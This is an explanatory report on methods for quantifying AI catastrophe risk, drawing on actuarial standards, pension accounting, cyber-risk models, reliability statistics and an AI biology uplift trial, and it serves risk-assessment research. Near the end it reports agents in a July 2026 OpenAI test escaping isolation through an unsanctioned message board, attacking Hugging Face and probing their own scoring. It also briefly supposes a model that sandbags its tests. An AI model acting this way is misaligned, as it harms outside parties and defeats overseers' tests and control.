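Until about 1990, most US property insurers estimated catastrophe losses from 20 to 30 years of records. They divided catastrophe losses by ordinary losses over the whole period and multiplied the result by the ordinary losses they expected in the coming year. Suppose an insurer had paid $100 million a year in ordinary claims for 25 years and $250 million in total for catastrophes. The ratio is 10%, so the insurer adds $10 million a year to its expected losses. If a hurricane then costs it $500 million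 in year 26, the ratio rises to 29%, even though hurricanes may be no more likely than before.

Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994 exposed the weakness of relying only on historical insurance data. The Actuarial Standards Board responded with Standard No. 39, *Treatment of Catastrophe Losses in Property/Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (2000). An actuary who uses an insurer's past losses should consider adjusting them for changes such as population shifts and new building codes, and should consider how much the result would change with a different period of years. The actuary turns to outside data and models only if he or she then believes that the historical insurance data "do not sufficiently represent the exposure to catastrophe losses".

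Catastrophe models later became routine, and in 2021 the board approved a revision. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 39* (2024) explained that actuaries no longer treated historical data "as the default" and that the old text did not adequately cover cyberattacks, terrorism or the effects of climate change. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 39* (2026) is the second draft, which the board approved in March 2026 after receiving ten comment letters.

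| | 2000 standard | December 2024 draft | March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Relatively infrequent events with unusually large total losses | "Extreme events", with "catastrophe" kept for those above a set threshold | Low-frequency events with severe or widespread potential effects, including cyberattacks and pandemics |
| Basic methods | Historical insurance data and, if they fall short, other data or models | Historical data, catastrophe models, scenario analysis or a combination | Historical data or catastrophe models, which now include scenario analysis |
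| Work covered | Setting insurance rates | Also capital, stress tests and other estimates of future cost | Same as the 2024 draft |

The second draft still gives historical data a kind of priority, since it says the actuary "should consider using catastrophe model output" if the historical data are insufficient. In a comment dated 1 July 2026 for the American Academy of Actuaries' Casualty Practice Council, Kent (2026) objected that this wording implies that actuaries should use models only when the data are inadequate. The council proposed that the actuary "may consider" a model whether or not the data are sufficient. That would describe current practice better, but it would remove the duty to consider models, even for an actuary with almost no useful data. The board could avoid this by keeping "should consider" for cases where the data are insufficient and adding "may" for all others.

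The board has rejected similar proposals to soften its wording elsewhere. One commenter wanted to replace "should consider" with "may" in the guidance on reviewing more than one model, and another wanted to replace "should assess" with "should consider" in the guidance on whether a model leaves out relevant costs.

The draft favours stochastic models, which simulate many possible events with their probabilities, when such models are available and suitable. Under the draft, they may not be suitable when industry data omit relevant losses, future losses depend on changing law, the models are at an early stage, harm takes a long time to appear, or new risks may emerge after the insurer has agreed to provide cover. Liability for harm caused by AI could meet all five conditions. When the models are unsuitable, the actuary should consider working through specific scenarios or using another reasonable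 alternative. A scenario analysis may be purely narrative, so it doesn't always produce a probability.

Finally, the actuary "should be satisfied" that the estimates reasonably reflect the expected distribution of losses. Several commenters called this check redundant, but the board kept it. The check has become less specific since 2000, when the actuary had to be satisfied about the expected frequency and severity of catastrophes. Two commenters had pointed out that frequency and severity can be difficult to specify.

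The draft's disclosure rules are considerably stronger than those in the 2000 text. The actuary would have to list the perils identified, describe the data, methods and assumptions, and give the rationale for them, including for the choice of catastrophe model. A reader could then see, for example, that an estimate of AI losses covered cyberattacks but not a loss of control. But the draft would drop one useful requirement. Under the 2000 text, an actuary who is legally required to use a rate other than their own must tell the client or employer about any material difference between the two. The draft refers instead to the weaker rule in No. 41.

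AI appears only in the standard's background appendix, where the board notes that recent advances may create new sources of catastrophic liability. The appendix also includes near misses among the events an actuary may need to consider, and gives the example of hackers who break into a company's systems but are caught before they reach customers' data. People who estimate AI risk could borrow much of this approach, but the standard would cover only part of their work because it applies to future costs in property and casualty insurance and similar arrangements. It would not govern an estimate of how many people an AI-assisted biological attack might kill.

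The Actuarial Standards Board does not appear to have published a final version of the revised standard by early December 2026. Its *Setting the Standard* page lists meetings on 21–23 September and 2–4 December, and the board could have considered the revision at either. A revised standard would take effect four months after adoption, and the 2000 version applies until then.

### British and European rules

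The UK's closest equivalent to No. 56 is Technical Actuarial Standard 100, a set of general principles for technical actuarial work. A regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, issues it, whereas American actuaries write their own standards.

The EU's Solvency II regime, which sets how much capital insurers must hold, includes rules on expert judgement that apply to the insurance company. In the US, an actuary whose employer insists on a poor assumption can disclose the disagreement and continue the work. A rule on the company makes the employer answerable for the assumption too. However, a rule on the individual still applies when the actuary works for a client outside the insurance industry.

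### Whether standards bring estimates closer together

There is little direct evidence that actuarial standards reduce disagreement. In 2026 a group of US insurance regulators evaluated several vendors' wildfire models under No. 38, the board's standard on catastrophe models, and found "increasing model consistency", according to Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting Update* (2026). But the regulators were considering whether to add wildfire to their capital requirements, not testing the standard's effect. The models may have converged because the vendors learned from the same fires.

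Public pensions in the United States show more clearly what a standard can leave unsettled, because so much depends on one assumption, the discount rate, which converts a future payment into its value today. If a plan must pay $100 million in 20 years, that payment is worth $25.8 million today at a discount rate of 7%, because $25.8 million would grow to $100 million if it earned 7% every year. At 4%, the payment is worth $45.6 million today. If the plan holds $25 million, it looks 97% funded at 7% and 55% funded at 4%.

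US pension standards once let actuaries choose from a "best-estimate range", which could be wide. Suppose an actuary expects the plan's investments to return 7% a year over the 20 years, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points in any one year, and uses the middle half of the likely outcomes as the range. If the years are independent, the standard deviation of the 20-year average is 12/√20, or about 2.7 points. The range is then 7% plus or minus about 1.8 points, or 5.2% to 8.8%. The same promise is worth about $36 million at the lowest rate and $19 million at the highest, so two actuaries could differ almost twofold and both be within the range.

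The board later replaced the range with a requirement that the assumption be "reasonable". An actuary could no longer defend an optimistic rate merely by showing that it fell inside the range. But "reasonable" has no numerical boundary. Public plans continued to use rates based on the returns they expected from their investments, and the new wording did not settle whether they should.

Supporters of those rates point out that plans use the calculation to set contributions. If the investments earn 7%, a plan that assumes 4% will overcharge today's taxpayers for the benefit of later ones. A government is also likely to last long enough to recover from decades of poor market returns.

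Critics reply that the plan owes the same pensions no matter how much its investments earn. If the plan moves its money from bonds to shares and raises its discount rate from 5% to 7%, the reported value of its promise falls from $37.7 million to $25.8 million, even though it owes pensioners the same payments and has taken on more risk. These critics argue that the rate should reflect how certain the payments are, so a firm promise should be discounted at close to the yield on safe bonds.

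An expected return is a sensible basis for a contribution budget, provided that someone plans for shortfalls, while a low-risk rate better estimates the cost of securing the promise. The mistake is to present a figure based on the expected return as the cost of securing the promise.

The board eventually dealt with this by amending No. 4, its standard on measuring pension obligations, to require actuaries to disclose a low-risk measure of the liability, which a plan can show beside the figure based on expected returns. STUMP's *Revisiting Actuarial Standards* (2020), a blog post written while the board was still consulting, called No. 4 "very contentious". GoActuary's *ASB Approves Second Exposure Draft of ASOP No. 4* records that the second draft renamed the measure, which the first had called the "Investment Risk Defeasement Measure". One objection to disclosing it is that readers may mistake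 the larger figure for a debt that is due now, or for the amount the plan ought to contribute. An actuary can reduce that danger by explaining the figure, but without it readers can't tell how much of the plan's apparent health depends on investment returns.

Reporting a second figure based on a common discount rate does not reduce the spread in the first, but it can make reports easier to compare. Suppose two pension plans each owe $100 million in 20 years. If one assumes a return of 6% and the other 8%, they will report liabilities of $31.2 million and $21.5 million. If both also report a figure using a low-risk rate of 4%, that figure will be $45.6 million for each, and readers will see that the plans owe the same amount. Pension actuaries can take a low-risk rate from the bond market. People who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe have no comparable market price, so they would have to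 agree among themselves on the values in a shared reference case.

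## Choosing the harm, the scenarios and the structure of the model

Before estimators can agree on the values in a reference case, they have to agree on what they are estimating. Suppose a regulator asks, "How likely is it that advanced AI will significantly increase serious cyberattacks?" Two analysts who expect the same events could answer 5% and 90% if one is thinking of an attack that shuts down a national power grid next year and the other is thinking of a decade of more convincing scam emails.

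A well-defined version of the question might read: "What is the probability that ransomware attacks by organised criminal groups will cost US companies with fewer than 500 employees more than $5 billion in total during 2027, if the groups can use any AI model released by the end of 2026 with its safeguards removed? How much lower would the probability be if they had no AI?" Ransomware is software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. This version specifies the harm, its minimum size, the period, the AI systems involved and the state of their safeguards. Answering it would give both the total risk and the part that AI adds.

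### Fixing the quantity

AI companies have often left these points open. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the companies' safety frameworks and found thresholds that relied on undefined words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant". Some didn't specify whether the person using the model was a novice or an expert. A few companies had used numbers. Magic, an AI start-up, based part of its threshold on a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI proposed a threshold of doubled productivity on key hacking tasks in its 2023 draft framework, but later dropped it. These numbers are easier to check, but they still measure help to attackers rather than harm to victims.

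A harm can be measured per incident or per year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the expected economic damage per year from several kinds of attack. California's SB 53 instead sets a threshold of $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Ten thousand attacks a year that each cause $200,000 of damage add up to $2 billion, but none comes near the Californian threshold. One $2 billion attack every ten years is well over the threshold, though it averages only $200 million a year.

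Estimators who give a risk for a period should also state the exposure they assume, meaning how much AI is used. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites aviation guidance that requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Airlines can fly twice as much without changing that rate. AI has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour, so a yearly estimate may double because twice as many people use AI, even if each use is as safe as before.

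The assumption about safeguards can matter as much as the choice of AI system. In their cyber estimates, Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous capabilities, either by getting round its safeguards or by modifying a model that anyone can download. This assumption is reasonable for a downloadable model, but it overstates the risk from a model whose safeguards work. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice need figures both with and without safeguards.

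Added risk depends on the baseline, the level of risk that the estimator subtracts. Jackson and colleagues criticize companies for comparing a new model with earlier AI models instead of with a world without AI. If each of five successive models raises the risk by 20%, every report will show a modest increase, but the risk will end up about two and a half times as high as it began. A baseline without AI avoids this problem but gets harder to measure as attackers adopt AI. In a world without AI, no AI system can escape human control, so the added risk of a loss of control is the whole risk.

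### SaferAI's scenario method

Once the question is fixed, the estimator needs a risk model that can answer it. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, builds one for each kind of attack. Murray and colleagues set out the method in six steps:

1. List the possible attackers, targets and types of attack, and choose which combinations to model.
2. Build a risk model for each scenario from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
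3. Set a baseline value for each factor, assuming that attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose tests of AI capability that bear on each factor.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if attackers had an AI system that could pass tests of a given difficulty.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times to produce a spread of yearly losses.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $300,000. The baseline loss is

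100 × 20 × 0.05 × $300,000 = $30 million a year.

If AI raises these figures to 120 groups, 25 attempts, 8% and $350,000, the loss becomes $84 million, of which AI has added $54 million.

To estimate the probability of success, SaferAI breaks an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as gaining access to a network or moving between machines. When attackers have several routes through a step, the modeller has to specify how the routes combine. Suppose a group can get in by phishing or through a software flaw, and each route works 20% of the time. If the group can try both independently, it gets in 36% of the time (1 − 0.8<sup>2</sup>). If the first attempt would alert the victim and rule out the second, the chance is still 20%.

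In their cyber application, Murray and colleagues modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. With AI at the level of October 2025, the expected loss was above the baseline in seven scenarios. The expected loss across the nine scenarios was higher still for a hypothetical AI that could do every task in the two hacking benchmarks they used. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

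The two scenarios in which losses fell, elite espionage and ransomware against large companies, show how a mismatch in method can look like an effect of AI. The baselines came from incident data and expert review, but AI models played the part of experts in estimating what would change. They sometimes gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI used a distribution whose mean is

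(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

If the lowest, most likely and highest values are $0.5 million, $1 million and $13.5 million, the weighted mean is $3 million. Lowering the highest value to $1.5 million reduces the mean to $1 million, even though the most likely value is unchanged. Murray and colleagues think this effect contributed to the two falls, along with the simulated experts' view that current AI tools could hinder skilled attackers. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

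### Probabilistic risk assessment with bands

SaferAI's method works best when the estimator can name an attacker and a sequence of steps. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system instead. It adapts the method nuclear engineers use to work through possible equipment failures, so that the assessor examines what the system can do, what specialist knowledge it has, what its tools and access allow, and which parts of society it could affect.

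For each of these aspects, the assessor traces possible paths forward from the system to a harm, and backward from a harm to what would make it possible. The assessor then judges the likelihood and severity of each path and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. According to Murray and colleagues, the suggested formula for likelihood multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if they do. For example, probabilities of 50%, 10% and 2% give a likelihood of 0.1%.

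The assessor reports a band instead of an exact figure. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that without historical data, estimates should be in coarse ranges, such as powers of ten. If a band runs from one in 1,000 to one in 100, two assessors who privately favour one in 800 and one in 200 will report the same result, which is sensible if no evidence could settle their disagreement. However, a safeguard that cuts the risk from one in 200 to one in 400 won't change the band, so a company may get no credit on the report card for halving the risk. Bands also leave combined risks imprecise. If ten independent risks all fall in this band, the chance that at least one occurs could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

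The method assumes that assessors working from a good list of a system's aspects will find the important hazards, including ones with no precedent. It suits a broad first survey of a new general-purpose model better than a close comparison of two safeguards.

### A Bayesian network for thresholds

Jackson and colleagues begin with a threshold that society doesn't want AI to cross and work back to the conditions that would make crossing it likely. They represent conditions and defences as nodes in a Bayesian network, with arrows from each node to those it influences. In their phishing example, the quality of AI-written messages and the strength of email filters affect whether an employee opens a malicious email. The example contains no real estimate, but invented numbers can show how such a network operates.

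| Quality of message | Share of messages | Chance of passing the filter | Chance an employee opens it once it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| Expert | 40% | 30% | 20% |

The chance that an employee opens a given message is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 2.7%. If a new AI model raises the share of expert messages to 90%, the chance rises to about 5.5%. A regulator with a threshold of 5% would know that AI had crossed it. With the original shares, an investigator who finds an opened message can use the same network to infer an 89% chance that it was of expert quality (0.024/0.027).

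This structure suits a regulator who wants to follow a risk as evidence arrives. It assumes that the arrows capture the main influences and that someone keeps them up to date. An ordinary Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other. The number of inputs also grows fast. An outcome that depends on four conditions, each with three states, needs 81 sets of probabilities, and one that depends on six needs 729. Jackson and colleagues found no standard method for turning test results into these probabilities, and point out that no network can determine how much risk society should tolerate.

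SaferAI's risk models combine Bayesian networks with random simulation, which they run on experts' ranges, although Jackson and colleagues present the networks as an alternative to simulation, which they say usually needs historical data. The more important difference between the two groups' models is that SaferAI's follow one kind of attack from start to finish, while Jackson and colleagues' map the wider conditions that make attacks more or less likely to succeed.

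| | SaferAI's method | Adapted probabilistic risk assessment | Bayesian network for thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An attacker, a target and a type of attack | The AI system's abilities, knowledge and access | A threshold that AI should not cross |
| Result | A spread of yearly losses for each scenario | Bands of likelihood and severity | The probability of crossing the threshold |
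| Main assumption | The chosen scenarios represent the rest, and an attack needs every listed step | The list of aspects leads assessors to the important hazards | The arrows capture the main influences, without loops |
| Best use | Comparing safeguards against known kinds of attack | Surveying unfamiliar hazards | Monitoring a risk as evidence arrives |

### Which scenarios to include

After choosing a structure, an estimator still makes choices within it that can change the result. SaferAI's cyber work started from five levels of attacker, 16 sectors of critical infrastructure and seven types of attack, which give 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues narrowed these to nine scenarios by favouring attacks that had been common, dropping unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and removing near-duplicates. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected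 AI to give attackers noticeable help.

That last rule affects how to read the results. If researchers select attacks that they expect AI to make worse, finding that AI makes most of them worse is only weak evidence about cyberattacks in general. The rule is reasonable for finding out where AI might do the most damage, but a reader who sees only "seven out of nine" could easily conclude that AI makes most cyberattacks worse.

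Favouring common attacks can also mean missing new kinds. Experts told Murray and colleagues that AI might produce entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. Murray and colleagues reply that such cases probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. They may be right, but attackers' methods can change a great deal in a year. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations within a month. By that November, Anthropic had reported a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work with little human direction. Estimators who rely on past attacks should therefore say how recent the records are and why they expect the coming year to resemble them.

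### How finely to split the steps

Smaller steps are often easier to judge and to match with a particular test of AI capability. They also help defenders see where an attack is most likely to fail. But splitting a step can change the estimate without any new information. An expert might give an attacker a 50% chance of breaking into a network, then give each of five stages of the break-in an 80% chance, which multiplies out to 33%. The expert's overall figure may have allowed for routes that the five stages leave out, or the expert may have overlooked how quickly probabilities shrink when multiplied.

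Murray and colleagues split a step until experts can estimate each part and the parts capture the different ways AI could help. They stop when choosing particular sub-steps would introduce more error than estimating the step as a whole. For attacks by states, whose methods are often secret, their cyber models keep "initial access" as a single step. They also try not to count the same failure twice. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of being caught while stealing data. If the model includes that chance under both "evading defences" and "removing data", the estimated probability of getting through falls from 70% to 49%.

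Two simplifications in SaferAI's models tend to lower the risk estimate. An attacker has to complete every listed step, so a thief who gets away with half the data counts as having failed. The models also leave out the small extra probability that modellers sometimes add for unknown routes. If two known routes are independent and each succeeds 10% of the time, the attacker succeeds by at least one of them 19% of the time. Adding an independent third route with a 5% chance would raise that to 23%.

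More detail in a model is useful only if the evidence can support it. Jackson and colleagues report that participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* doubted that the evidence is usually sufficient, and warned that a detailed model built on sparse data may look more accurate than it is.

### Whether the steps are independent

SaferAI's models are sometimes easy to mistake for a simple product of independent probabilities. In fact, each expert estimates the chance of passing a step on the assumption that the attacker has passed the one before. For three steps, the exact rule is

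P(all three) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two).

The question must make clear that "given that the attacker has passed the second step" means the attacker has passed every step up to that point. An expert who considers the second step by itself will miss what success at the first step revealed about the attacker's skill.

The model leaves out other connections between factors. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more criminals would probably try an attack if its chance of success rose, but they don't link the two factors. Errors in several factors can also have the same cause. If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, perhaps because the system deliberately underperforms, every estimate that relies on their tests will be too low.

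Modelling every connection between parameters quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might depend on each other, so five parameters have ten pairs, and the ten factors in SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small companies have 45. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence with little justification, but also that estimating the connections can add more uncertainty than it removes. A practical compromise is to model the few connections that could plausibly change the result and list the ones left out. For example, an attacker's skill can have its own node that feeds into several steps.

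### Why partial coverage gives a lower bound

Expected losses can't be negative, so leaving out a scenario can only reduce the total. If the estimates for the included scenarios are accurate and the scenarios don't overlap, their sum is a lower bound on the whole risk. SaferAI's figures may also be low because, according to Murray and colleagues, the ranges describe uncertainty about average losses and can miss rare, extreme losses. Murray and colleagues think estimators should model those separately.

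A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but not that it is acceptable. Suppose a regulator will tolerate expected losses of $1 billion a year. If the losses from nine scenarios add up to $1.2 billion, the risk is over the limit however much the missing scenarios would add. If they add up to $600 million, the regulator still can't approve the system, because the missing scenarios might add another $500 million. To approve it, the regulator would need an upper bound or a good argument that the missing scenarios would add little.

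Ranking safeguards is less demanding. If one safeguard prevents $200 million of losses in the nine scenarios and another prevents $100 million, the first is the better choice unless the second prevents at least $100 million more than the first in the scenarios left out. That could happen if the first stops only phishing and the second protects against almost everything, so ranking safeguards still requires checking what the missing scenarios have in common.

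The lower bound applies only to total risk. AI might help defenders more than attackers in some of the missing scenarios, in which case including those scenarios would reduce the estimate of added risk.

### What a standard could require at this stage

A standard of practice could fix the harm and the period, and require estimators to state the baseline and the assumed safeguards before choosing any values. It could also require them to list the scenarios they considered, explain why they dropped each group they left out, and say whether the result is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound. An estimator who offered a lower bound as evidence that a system was safe would then clearly breach the standard. Estimators could also explain the level of detail they chose for the main steps of the risk model, and name the most important dependencies it ignores.

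A standard should leave the choice of model structure open for now, as the actuaries' standard on modelling does. Jackson and colleagues point out that a regulator who wants to rank safeguards may need a different model from one who wants to enforce a threshold. The standard could be more specific in cybersecurity, where estimators could describe attacks in MITRE's categories so that readers can compare their models step by step. Biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control have no equivalent catalogue, so estimators in those fields would have to define their own steps and publish the definitions.

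## Setting values when there is no loss history

Once estimators have defined the steps of a risk model, they need a value for each one. For the worst AI risks they have no past claims to consult, since no AI system has yet helped to cause a pandemic or permanently escaped human control. The absence of these disasters so far is still evidence about how likely they are, and estimators can calculate how strong that evidence is with simple arithmetic.

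### What a run without disasters proves

Suppose a harm has the same chance, p, of occurring in each of n independent trials. A trial could be one AI system running for one year. The chance of getting through all n trials without the harm is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. An estimator who has seen no harm can ask how large p would have to be for such a clean run to have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

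When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n.

If n trials produce no events, an estimator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000 a year, the estimator needs about 30,000 system-years without an event.

The result is an upper limit, not a best guess. After 300 system-years without a loss, the limit is 1% a year, but the true rate could be 1 in 150 or 1 in a million, and the loss-free record barely distinguishes between them.

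The limit also depends on what counts as a trial. For a global catastrophe, a trial is one year for the whole world, and the public has had capable chatbots for only about four years. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 53% a year (1 − 0.05<sup>1/4</sup>). Hardly anyone has proposed a figure that high, so the absence of a catastrophe so far rules out few of the proposed figures.

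For small, unrelated errors, a company can reasonably count 30,000 copies of its model running for a year as 30,000 trials. But if the copies share a flaw that one event could trigger in all of them, the year is closer to a single trial.

### Why changing AI systems break the comparison

The rule of three also assumes that p stays the same. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined what this means for software whose failure can kill people. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers running ten copies continuously would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure.

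Engineers usually repair bugs as they find them during testing, and each repair creates a new program with its own failure rate. "Reliability growth models" are meant to predict the new rate from how quickly earlier repairs reduced the old one. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Even on the generous assumption that this trend would continue, they found that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required reliability, and that testers would take about 340,000 years just to find the last of those bugs.

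AI developers change their systems more drastically than this. They retrain the model, connect it to new tools and give it longer tasks, while users find new uses for it. Suppose a company has 30,000 clean system-years, divided equally among three versions of a model. If there is no justification for counting the earlier versions' records, the current version has only 10,000 clean years, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. A version released last month may have almost no record.

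Conservative Bayesian inference is a disciplined way to combine a record without failures with other evidence. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing and then updates those probabilities. The evidence rarely justifies so much detail. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the conservative version requires assessors to state only some of their beliefs. The assessor considers every starting distribution that fits those beliefs and reports the least favourable result.

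Suppose that, from evidence about a system's design, an assessor is 80% confident that its yearly failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The assessor wants to know whether the rate is below 1 in 1,000. In the worst case that fits this belief, there is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000. After n clean system-years, the assessor's confidence is

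0.8 × 0.9999<sup>n</sup> / (0.8 × 0.9999<sup>n</sup> + 0.2 × 0.999<sup>n</sup>).

This comes to 91% after 1,000 clean years and 98% after 3,000, so the testing is useful. If the assessor wants to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the worst case puts the remaining 20% just above that figure. A clean run is then almost equally likely under both possibilities, so confidence stays at 80% however long the run lasts. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes cases where the starting evidence is weak, the tests may resemble one another, and a cautious assessor's confidence eventually falls as the clean run gets longer.

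The method therefore works best when assessors have good reason to trust a system before they test it. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) make this point about self-driving cars, for which road miles alone can't establish very low accident rates. Such trust is harder to justify for a large AI model, because its developers didn't design its behaviour piece by piece and can't inspect it that way.

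Assessors can also carry evidence over from an earlier setting if they can argue that the new one is no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that has completed 200 scenarios in a new area without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from an older, somewhat harder area raises confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%, and more evidence from the old area adds almost nothing. An AI developer could make a similar argument for a minor update. The argument would be much less convincing for a new model with new abilities, since those abilities may be what makes it dangerous.

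Aircraft regulators face a milder version of this problem. Airbus A320s have made more than 62 million flights, but *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that test flights before certification might number only about 1,000. To certify an aircraft, regulators need only enough evidence to cover the first six months of a small fleet, not the aircraft's whole service life. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. AI companies could also release models in stages, but a developer that replaces its model every few months would keep returning to the first stage.

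### Analogous losses and benchmarks

When estimators can't get enough direct experience, the most familiar substitute is losses from similar events. But even these losses can be hard to find until a law makes people report them. Lawfare traces the market for data-breach insurance to a 2002 California law that required companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their personal information. Victims began to sue, companies had measurable costs, and insurers began to offer cover.

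An estimator who uses losses from an analogous risk needs to show that the same process produces the harm in both risks, or adjust for the difference. This is easier for the size of a loss than for its frequency. A factory that shuts down for a week loses about the same amount whether a human or an AI agent broke into its network, but the number of break-ins could change greatly if agents make attacks cheaper.

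Records of AI incidents are more directly relevant, but estimators still have to decide what to divide them by. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares an index of reported incidents with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80%. That fall is relevant to the risk of a single use, while the doubling is relevant to society's total risk. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the worst losses are growing, from an invented airline refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025, and an average over many small incidents would hide that growth.

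Benchmarks, or standard tests of what an AI model can do, are cheaper and available as soon as the model exists. They can show that a model has a particular skill and is better at it than the previous model. But a score of 80% doesn't mean that an attacker who uses the model will succeed 80% of the time. To estimate the attacker's chance of success from the score, an estimator must assume that the test resembles the real task and that the attacker can get the same performance from the model. The estimator also needs a measured relationship between scores and success, which usually doesn't exist.

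### What the Hong trial found

Biology is a good test of that last assumption, because by 2025 leading models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests. Researchers can measure uplift directly by comparing the success of people who have access to AI with that of people who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together model how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence.

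Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data were compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half, so the trial didn't show that AI had no effect.

The range is so wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI got further through the steps of most tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

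After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. That is probably the best figure an estimator could take from the trial, but it applies to one kind of person, one kind of task and the models of mid-2025. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Many also made limited use of the models, and 40% never uploaded an image. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and developers have since released much more capable models.

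Applying the typical-task figure to each of the three core tasks and multiplying would also be a mistake. That gives an uplift of about 2.9 (1.42<sup>3</sup>), but the researchers' model put the uplift for completing the core sequence at 1.32. Uplift figures also don't measure how many people would attempt an attack. A 1.4-fold uplift could matter a great deal if a thousand novices tried each year, but it would add nothing to the risk if none did.

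### Precursors and the Hugging Face incident

A precursor is an event that could have led to the harm but did not. One example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in a cybersecurity test meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. The incident is also a warning about benchmarks, because a high score is poor evidence of skill if the model may have interfered with the scoring.

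The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated their investigation on events between 7 and 13 July. They didn't examine earlier incidents in training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and the agents were often unreliable.

The incident shows that agents can coordinate an attack on an outside company without anyone asking them to, so an estimator can no longer give that step a probability close to zero. Estimating a rate from the incident is much harder. The 700 attackers were about 58% of the agents on the message board, or 1.4% of all the agents if OpenAI launched 50,000 in total. Neither percentage is the chance that a typical agent will attack someone, because these agents worked on similar tasks and acted on one another's messages, which for most purposes makes the 700 attackers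 one event.

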